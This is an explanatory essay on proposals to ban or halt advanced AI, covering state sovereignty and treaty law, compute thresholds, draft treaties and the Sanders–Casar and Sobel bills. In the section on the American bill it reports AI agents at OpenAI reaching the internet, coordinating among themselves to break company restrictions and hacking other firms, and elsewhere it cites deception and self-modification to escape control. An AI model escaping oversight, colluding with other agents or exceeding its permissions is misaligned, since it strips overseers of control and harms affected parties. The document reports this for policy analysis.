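# Proposals to abolish AI development and the problem of state sovereignty

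## Abolition, arms control and state sovereignty

Proposals to abolish AI development would have governments prohibit the most powerful kinds of artificial intelligence, instead of supervising or slowing the companies that build them. A well-known example is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on building AI that far surpasses humans at intellectual work. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

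A parliament can enact such a prohibition only for its own territory, and companies in more than one country are building advanced AI. Whether a ban could work therefore depends on how states can bind themselves when none has to obey another.

### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It contains a large network of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. They run examples through it and adjust the weights whenever it makes a mistake. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced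 AI of the day, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing.

Developers begin training a frontier model with pre-training, feeding the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want, penalise the ones they do not, and test the model until it meets their specifications. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference, or running the finished model, happens each time a user asks it something. It uses the same kinds of chips, but a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

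Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. A ban is therefore most effective when it applies to training, before the weights exist.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed, by contrast, is the number of operations it performs per second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so it would need about 16,000 years to complete that run. A hundred thousand H100s would need 58 days at full speed, though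 in practice chips run well below full speed.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reports that by December 2025 a single data centre could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than twenty times in a month.

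Training compute is an attractive measure for a ban because a developer or an inspector can calculate it before the model exists, from the number of chips and the time they will run. But it is an imperfect guide to ability, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer, and less from size alone. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of its ability with less computation.

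Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, specifies "all cognitive tasks", while the Future of Life Institute's definition uses "essentially all". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only match humans across the same range. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, because such systems might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. None of these definitions comes with a test that an inspector could apply to a model still in training, which helps to explain why the draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP).

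### From regulation to abolition

Governments that want to restrain a technology have several courses open to them, and the word "ban" can hide which one a writer means.

| Term | What governments do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Set rules for making and using a thing that stays lawful | Drivers need a licence and must keep to the speed limit |
| Pacing | Let development continue but hold down its speed | A town grants fifty building permits a year so that its sewers can keep up |
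| Halt | Stop further development for as long as stated safety conditions remain unmet | An inspector closes a restaurant until the owner has got rid of the rats |
| Non-proliferation | Keep a technology from spreading beyond the states that already have it | Parents who drink wine keep it from their children |
| Arms control | Agree limits on weapons that they could build or already hold | Two quarrelling neighbours agree to keep no more than one guard dog each |
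| Abolition | Prohibit a technology with no planned date for resuming | Many countries forbid builders to use asbestos and have no plan to allow it again |

By these definitions, the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* are asking for a halt, because governments could lift the prohibition once scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Scher and colleagues also propose a halt, which they think might last decades. The difference between such a long halt and abolition matters in a negotiation, though it may look small, particularly while nobody knows how to meet the conditions. A government that accepts a halt keeps its claim to any future benefits of the technology, and it has to agree with its rivals on who will decide whether the conditions have been met.

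Non-proliferation lets the states that already have a technology keep it while the rest go without, whereas arms control requires powerful states to restrain themselves. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds that, for powerful technologies with military uses, non-proliferation combined with norms about use is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong historical precedent. An agreement to stop frontier development in the United States and China would be arms control, so that precedent offers it little support.

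### Consent and the veto

Sovereignty is a state's legal standing as the highest authority on its own territory, and it does not vary with the state's power. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", so Iceland and China are equally sovereign in law.

A treaty adds obligations only for the states that accept them. Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates neither duties nor rights "for a third State without its consent", meaning a state that is not a party. Under Article 35, such a state takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly and in writing. Governments usually consent by signing or ratifying (Article 11), and must then perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26). Article 52 voids a treaty obtained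 through a threat or use of force that breaches the UN Charter, but it does not mention economic sanctions, which are among the tools that Scher and colleagues would use on reluctant governments.

The consent rule applies even to states that have not joined the Vienna Convention. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a treaty database, describes the Convention as a codification of customary law that already bound states. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on a nearly identical article in a related convention, treats the rule as a fundamental principle of international law.

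Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows for a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law. But custom depends on what states generally do and accept as law, so it provides little basis for restricting a technology that the leading states are still building. If 190 countries ratified a ban on superintelligence and one country with large data centres declined, the treaty alone would give nobody a legal ground for stopping companies there from building it.

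The Charter also protects the state that declines. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against the territory or independence of any state. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and the preamble to the Vienna Convention lists non-interference in domestic affairs among the principles that the Charter embodies. A company training a model in a data centre in its own country appears to be a domestic matter.

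Article 2(7) of the UN Charter has an exception for enforcement by the Security Council, the UN body of fifteen states with primary responsibility for peace and security. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether a threat to the peace exists. It may then order economic and diplomatic sanctions (Article 41) and, if those would be inadequate, military action (Article 42). UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25), and their Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty (Article 103). The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council could in principle decide that a training run is such a threat and act against a state that had never signed a treaty on AI.

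The Security Council's voting rule limits this power in practice. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, substantive decisions need nine votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members, so China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block a measure alone. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. Removing the veto would require a Charter amendment, which all five would have to ratify under Article 108. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto, may recommend principles for disarmament but cannot impose them.

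The United States and China, which Scher and colleagues describe as the centres of most frontier AI development, both hold vetoes on the UN Security Council. The Council could lawfully coerce a small state that has one large data centre, but either of the two states whose restraint a ban needs most could block action against itself.

### The argument against a ban

Sovereignty does not rule out a ban, because a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and any number of states could sign one banning AI development. The objection from sovereignty is that the important states will not sign or will not comply. On this argument, a ban works only if every state capable of building the prohibited AI complies, but no authority can compel the strongest states to do so, and each of their governments fears stopping while the others continue.

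Advocates of a halt accept the need for near-universal compliance. Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that an American–Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere might delay others from catching up for a couple of years. These are rough guesses about how long a follower would need to reach the present frontier, and Scher and colleagues concede that the distance from there to superintelligence is unclear. Their argument does not require every country to comply, because a state without chips, engineers or access to somebody else's data centre cannot build a frontier model. However, more states will be able to build one as methods improve and chips spread.

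The behavior of great powers is consistent with the law on compulsion. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that this model of intrusive monitoring applies largely to regional powers. Great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive.

The fear of stopping alone matters most in the argument. Governments keep many treaties that nobody could force them to keep, because they prefer having the treaty to not having it. The lack of a world authority becomes a serious problem when a government expects to lose by complying. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports that leaders of great powers often equate progress in AI with an arms race and reason that a power that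 falls behind will soon see its status weaken. Vladimir Putin has predicted that whichever great power leads in AI will come to dominate the global order. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence nobody can control would endanger every country, including the one that built it, so a government that understood the danger would gain nothing by building it first.

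## What the proposals would prohibit

Proposals to ban AI range from an essay that calls for eliminating the whole technology to a one-sentence statement about systems more capable than any now on sale. They differ on what should happen to existing models and whether the ban should ever end. They also define the banned technology differently, so a model that would be destroyed under one proposal can be legal under another.

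### Eliminating AI altogether

The broadest proposal comes from the writer Bill Weinberg, who argues in *AI: The Case for Abolition* (June 2026) that the only legitimate demand concerning AI is "its total elimination". The essay makes no exception for medicine or science and sets no condition for lifting the ban. Weinberg even faults Pope Leo XIV, whose May 2026 encyclical called for "disarming" AI, for conceding that some uses are helpful. In Weinberg's view, nobody can disarm AI because it is a weapon by nature.

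Weinberg gives ecological, epistemological and eschatological grounds for abolition. The ecological case draws on a United Nations University projection that the data centres behind AI will consume 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, nearly triple what Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria use together. The epistemological case is that a flood of AI-generated material makes people care less whether anything is true, and so prepares them for totalitarian rule. In the eschatological case, which concerns the ultimate fate of humanity, Weinberg expects brain implants such as those of Elon Musk's company Neuralink to give corporations direct control over thoughts and emotions.

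The first two grounds concern harms from AI already in use. No later discovery about safety would remove them, which is why Weinberg asks for abolition where most campaigners ask for a halt. But a government could address these harms with narrower measures, such as capping electricity use or restricting propaganda. The case for total elimination therefore also depends on Weinberg's claim that the technology cannot be separated from domination, which the essay supports mainly by analogy with nuclear weapons. Weinberg's precedent is the treaty banning those weapons, but none of the nine states that have them has signed it. The argument about implants concerns a different technology from the large models that run in data centres. The essay also never defines AI, so legislators would have to guess whether the ban covers spam filters and programs that read X-rays.

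### Destroying general-purpose models

Stop AI, an American protest group committed to non-violent civil disobedience, asks for somewhat less. Its proposal, circulating by September 2025, calls on governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models, destroy existing ones and permanently ban their development. It counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4. The group chose GPT-4 as the threshold because it could perform tasks in many domains without being specifically programmed for them, an ability that might in principle extend to automating AI research. Specialised tools could remain, though members of a profession could vote to keep them out of their work. Stop AI would also ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and destroy any that already exist.

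Stop AI's main argument for a permanent ban is that an AI more intelligent than people might one day want something that leads to human extinction, and no experiment can show that it never will. The group concludes that nobody should build such an AI, whatever diseases it might cure. No experiment can show that any other technology will stay safe forever either, so the argument depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, or who would accept strong evidence in place of proof, can reject the conclusion. Under Stop AI's standard, the ban could never end. The group also wants a new federal agency whose members must all believe that controlling such an AI is impossible.

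To make the ban enforceable, Stop AI defines it by training compute. Governments would first destroy any neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount the group attributes to GPT-4. The cap would then fall to 10^12 FLOP, because better algorithms will let developers build more capable systems with less compute. Systems above the lower cap would be phased out to avoid a collapse of infrastructure, though Stop AI prefers a swift phase-out to a slow one because it considers such a collapse better than extinction.

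The lower cap is far stricter than the group appears to realise. At 10^15 operations per second, one H100 would use up the entire allowance in:

10^12 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP per second = 0.001 seconds

That is one millisecond of work for one chip. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word or other small unit of data. A network with 100,000 weights could therefore legally be trained on fewer than two million words, and today's large language models have at least a million times as many weights.

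Stop AI describes its cap of 10^12 FLOP as similar in power to IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 "with 80 teraFLOPs". That figure is a speed of 80 trillion operations per second, while the cap is a total for a whole training run. Watson would have reached the cap in about an eightieth of a second. If Stop AI meant to limit speed instead, a computer running at 10^12 operations per second for a year would perform about 3 × 10^19 operations, roughly thirty million times the stated cap. The confusion matters because Stop AI expects the cap to leave room for innovation in specialised tools, but a total of 10^12 FLOP is only enough to train tiny networks.

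### Stopping new training above a ceiling

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also restricts training by the amount of compute used. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring.

One H100 chip running at full speed would need about 116 days to reach the lower threshold, where monitoring begins, and 32 years to reach the upper one. A university laboratory with ten such chips could train a model for eleven days without being monitored, while a company with a thousand would reach the upper threshold in under twelve days. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some five hundred times the upper threshold, so the treaty would prevent any company from training another model on the scale of today's frontier models.

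MIRI's proposal sets a ceiling at a tenth of Stop AI's first cap but is much milder on existing systems. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe, so hospitals and offices could keep using models that nobody would be allowed to train again. They would also restrict research, because a fixed ceiling protects less as algorithms improve.

The draft justifies a halt by citing the danger of extinction from a superintelligence that nobody can control, as well as misuse and conflict between states. These are dangers of building superintelligence too early. Governments could therefore end the halt once development can proceed without them, whereas Stop AI believes that will never be possible.

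### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. Their summary defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment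 of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill would also prohibit what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence.

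The sponsors justify the bill mainly by recent failures of control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies. In one case, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also point out that all three companies had promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuse them of racing ahead anyway. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control present systems, but weaker evidence that nobody ever will, as a permanent ban assumes.

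Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree even on milder rules, and that President Trump has resisted greater oversight. Current employees of AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed the bill. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake. It argues that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' worry about superintelligence, praised them for raising the issue but asked for a more measured approach.

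In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a smaller measure for the next Congress, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Casar thought some Republicans might support it.

### The British bill and ControlAI's treaty campaign

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, drafted the bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the British and American bills to the same growing fear of AI systems escaping human control.

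Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an AI system counts as a superintelligence if it could do grave harm to national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to human intelligence. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons on the bill that Sobel introduced, quotes essentially the same wording.

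This definition identifies the danger directly, but it departs from the ordinary meaning of the word. A program that could do nothing except disable military communications might qualify. An extremely intelligent system would also qualify, even if it had always obeyed its owners, because the definition depends on what a system can do.

Since a court could hardly wait for proof that a system can defeat the army, ControlAI's draft also reaches backwards to what it calls precursors:

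- **Resources.** The government must keep track of compute, and designated suppliers must record who uses it and for what.
- **Skills.** Developers must take precautions against material improvement in four abilities: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons.
- **Accelerants.** Nobody may work on AI that carries out AI research with material autonomy.

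The bill contains no pause on advanced AI in general, but its provisions on skills could make it risky to train almost any model more capable than the last. Under the draft, work designed to produce a material improvement in any of the four skills counts as facilitating superintelligence, which is a crime. If a developer's work does produce such an improvement, the court presumes a substantial risk, and the developer may be guilty of recklessness. Good intentions are no defence, so even a company that trained a model to find security flaws so that its customers could repair them would have reason to worry.

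The draft would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence. After a conviction, the court would have to order the weights, code and hardware involved to be destroyed, unless investigators needed them. Existing ordinary models could stay in use. The prohibition has no end date and no procedure for lifting it, so it would last until a later Parliament repealed it.

Sobel justified the prohibition on national security grounds, telling the Commons that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. Sobel compared such a system to a rogue power stationed inside the country's data centres, and argued that the UK cannot be "truly sovereign" if it allows anyone to develop one.

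Sobel's appeal to sovereignty supports a ban at home, but the same principle limits the ban's reach abroad. The draft creates no offence for activities carried out wholly abroad. It therefore obliges the government to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, with inspections and measures to induce other states to join. ControlAI campaigns for such a treaty separately from the bill. In a letter of 11 September, MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to pursue an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Sobel says more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules.

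The government does not support the bill. On the day Sobel introduced it, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. In October ministers proposed one such measure, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

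Private members' bills very rarely become law without government support, and they often get no debate. In the sitting transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025), members called out "Object" as each bill's title came up, after which the bill moved to a later Friday. The Commons had scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, when MPs debate a bill's general principles, for 13 November. Five days after that date, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described an upcoming debate led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake as the first of its kind, so Sobel's bill probably went undebated too.

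### Superintelligence alone

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is the narrowest of these proposals. It has no precursor clause, no compute threshold and no pause on other advanced AI, so every company could keep its existing models and improve them until they approached superintelligence. The prohibition would be lifted once there was scientific agreement on safety and public support. The statement cites concerns ranging from the loss of people's economic role and freedoms to human extinction.

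The statement's brevity helps explain how Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton could both sign it. Signatories did not have to agree on how close to superintelligence a company may come, or on who would judge how close it had come. A government drafting a law would have to settle both questions, and would probably lose some signatories' support by doing so.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a general pause and in November 2026 proposed pacing AI development instead. His proposal includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build its successor.

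### How the definitions sort real models

Small differences in wording can decide whether a ban on superintelligence covers products already on sale. The Future of Life Institute's definition requires a system to surpass humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the Sanders–Casar summary requires only that it match them across a "broad range". A model that equals skilled people at programming, mathematics, translation and legal research but cannot manage a long project would not meet the Institute's definition, but it could easily meet the one in the Sanders–Casar summary.

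On the day Sanders announced the legislation, OpenAI released its Astra model, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If it did qualify, Astra matched humans across the range of cognitive work and therefore met the summary's definition of superintelligence.

The definition may since have narrowed. Cappelletti and Roll Call both describe the bill unveiled on 23 September as covering systems that exceed human cognition, with no mention of matching it. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, narrows the category in another way, which would exclude a model that only answers questions well. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill describes superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long stretches, think at least as well as humans in most fields, and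 perhaps alter itself to escape human control.

The bill's most detailed critic, Del Schlangen, argues in the November 2026 issue of the magazine Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories develop today. Changing "match" to "exceed" would not answer this argument, which relies on the bill's precursor characteristics. The bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Schlangen quotes a press release in which the bill's sponsors said that today's models can do both.

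The argument is hard to dispute for hacking, because the sponsors' case for the bill depends on incidents in which current models hacked systems. It is less certain for research. Schlangen takes "automate" to cover models that already do part of the work, but a court might hold that a system automates the *process* of research only when it can do all of it. Schlangen also notes that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, which is awkward for Casar, who pointed to this bill when asked how a ban on it would work.

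The sponsors can answthat the bill is meant to cover some existing systems. Casar has said that AI models are already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should ban the uncontrollable ones immediately. In response to criticism that the bill goes too far, Casar has also said that it would not pause all AI, and has praised medical breakthroughs. A company might be able to keep a model by removing the prohibited capability, since the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

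This defence works for a specialised system with none of the listed traits, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but less well for general-purpose models. The ability to deceive draws on the same command of language and understanding of people that make a model useful, and developers may not be able to remove that ability and keep the model useful. Schlangen therefore seems to be right about the reach of the bill's precursor clause, though whether that reach is a fault depends on whether one shares the sponsors' view of current models.

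Compute thresholds avoid this kind of dispute but produce odd results. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, and about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released later that year. Both figures fall between MIRI's ceiling and Stop AI's first cap.

| Rule | DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B | Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) |
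|---|---|---|
| Weinberg: all AI | Eliminate | Eliminate |
| Stop AI: as capable as GPT-4 | Destroy | Destroy |
| Stop AI: first cap, 10^25 FLOP | Spare | Destroy |
| Stop AI: eventual cap, 10^12 FLOP | Phase out | Phase out |
| MIRI: ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | Train no more like them; current safe uses continue | Train no more like it; current safe uses continue |
| Sanders–Casar: superintelligence | Probably lawful; "broad range" leaves room for doubt | Same doubt, somewhat stronger |
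| Sanders–Casar: precursor traits | Banned if they show any one trait | Banned if it shows any one trait |
| Sobel: threat to UK security | Probably lawful to use; risky to improve in the four listed skills | Same |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Lawful | Lawful |

Stop AI's two tests for the same ban give different results for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Both models are at least as capable as GPT-4, so Stop AI's definition would ban them, but because of better methods, each needed at most half the compute the first cap allows. Further improvements will widen this gap, so any government that sets a compute limit will have to keep lowering it. These two models would also be difficult to destroy, because their developers published the weights and anybody may hold a copy.

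Under MIRI's rule, the same two models exceed the ceiling by factors of four and five. Both would still exceed it if the estimates were off by a factor of two, and officials could have applied the rule before training began. By contrast, someone has to build and test a model to decide whether it matches human cognition, can deceive people or could disable a police force, and the testers may disagree.

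Within one country, a court can settle disagreements over what "broad range" means, but no court has that authority over the United States and China unless both accept it. If a treaty between them used the Sanders–Casar definition, each government could sincerely classify its own best model as lawful and its rival's as superintelligent. A limit measured in FLOP gives them less to argue about, but it would forbid some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones.

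## What developers and governments would have to do at home

A government that joined a treaty against superintelligence would have to impose the ban on its own companies, universities and citizens. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed plan for doing so. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds deadlines and procedures. Under both drafts, each government would pass its own laws and find its own officials.

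### Stopping large training runs

Once the treaty took effect, developers would have to halt any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Post-training would have a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, which would also apply to any further training of models older than the treaty. A company could therefore keep selling its current model and adjust it modestly, but could not run another very long course of reinforcement learning on it, in which developers reward a model for good answers.

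The lower cap matters because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would submit its training code in advance and give the international authority's staff supervised access to its data. The *Tentative Draft* would count 30 days without a reply as approval, unless the authority asked for more time. The authority could also pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues would allow only methods from an approved list, so that an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. A two-thirds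 vote of the authority's executive council could permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

*Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill's pause on advanced AI covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and cannot end until the new department is fully staffed. Congress could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to pay for the staff. Once the pause ended, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The bill's 10^25 threshold is ten times MIRI's ceiling, so the pause would not stop anyone from training another model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

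### Registering and moving the chips

Officials cannot enforce a cap on training if they do not know where the chips are. The *Tentative Draft* gives each government 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared, monitored site. The government must also submit a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where it has them, and update it every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips must give 14 days' notice through the government. A broken chip counts as a working one until the authority certifies its destruction. Factories that the authority cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

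Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals. But three standard eight-chip servers in one building exceed it, so some university departments, hospitals and medium-sized companies would have to move their machines to a monitored site. Owners of smaller sets could keep them at home or in the office, as long as they did not link them into larger clusters or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring.

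Scher and colleagues expect police and intelligence agencies to find undeclared chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers. A rival government would want its own way to check the register.

### Why a limit on chips is not enough

At half their full speed, a reasonable assumption for a real training run, the chips in the largest unmonitored cluster would reach MIRI's ceiling in about four years:

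16 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^24 FLOP ÷ (8 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

Four years is a long time to keep a cluster hidden, but the figure assumes that training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in two years the same cluster could match today's 10^24 FLOP model with a ninth of the compute, in about five months.

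Governments could respond by lowering the limit. To keep the original level of protection, they would have to cut it from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than a single H100 after three. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

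### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It is probably too low for this purpose because the study covers pre-training but not post-training, and gains from post-training would also help someone with a small cluster.

Newer estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three that range from about threefold to fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because the data were so sparse. The highest overall estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, implies that the compute needed for a given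 ability halves every two months.

The choice of rate determines whether a 16-chip limit lasts for years or months. The table shows how long 16 H100s, working at half speed, would need to train a model that matches one that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today.

| Yearly improvement in methods | After one year of progress | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 16 months | 5 months |
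| 10-fold | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 60-fold | 3½ weeks | 10 hours |

The sixtyfold figure measures how efficiently developers can reproduce an ability that somebody has already achieved. Some of the gain probably comes from training small models on the outputs of larger ones. Under a halt no stronger models would appear, so this progress should slow once small models had caught up with the strongest ones built before it. But by then a government that wanted to keep small clusters well behind the frontier would already have failed.

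A better reason to expect a slowdown comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed. Even with other improvements described in the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

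Most of the remaining gain appears to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. The most important is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the older design needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest performance standard, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, methods have improved quickly partly because companies kept training larger models, so a cap on training alone would slow research. This is more reassuring about home computers than about 16-chip clusters. The largest network in their scaling experiments had 29 million weights. A run of 10^24 FLOP is much closer in size to the large runs for which they infer the greatest gains than to those experiments.

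### Whether the pace has risen

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before post-training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of the models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

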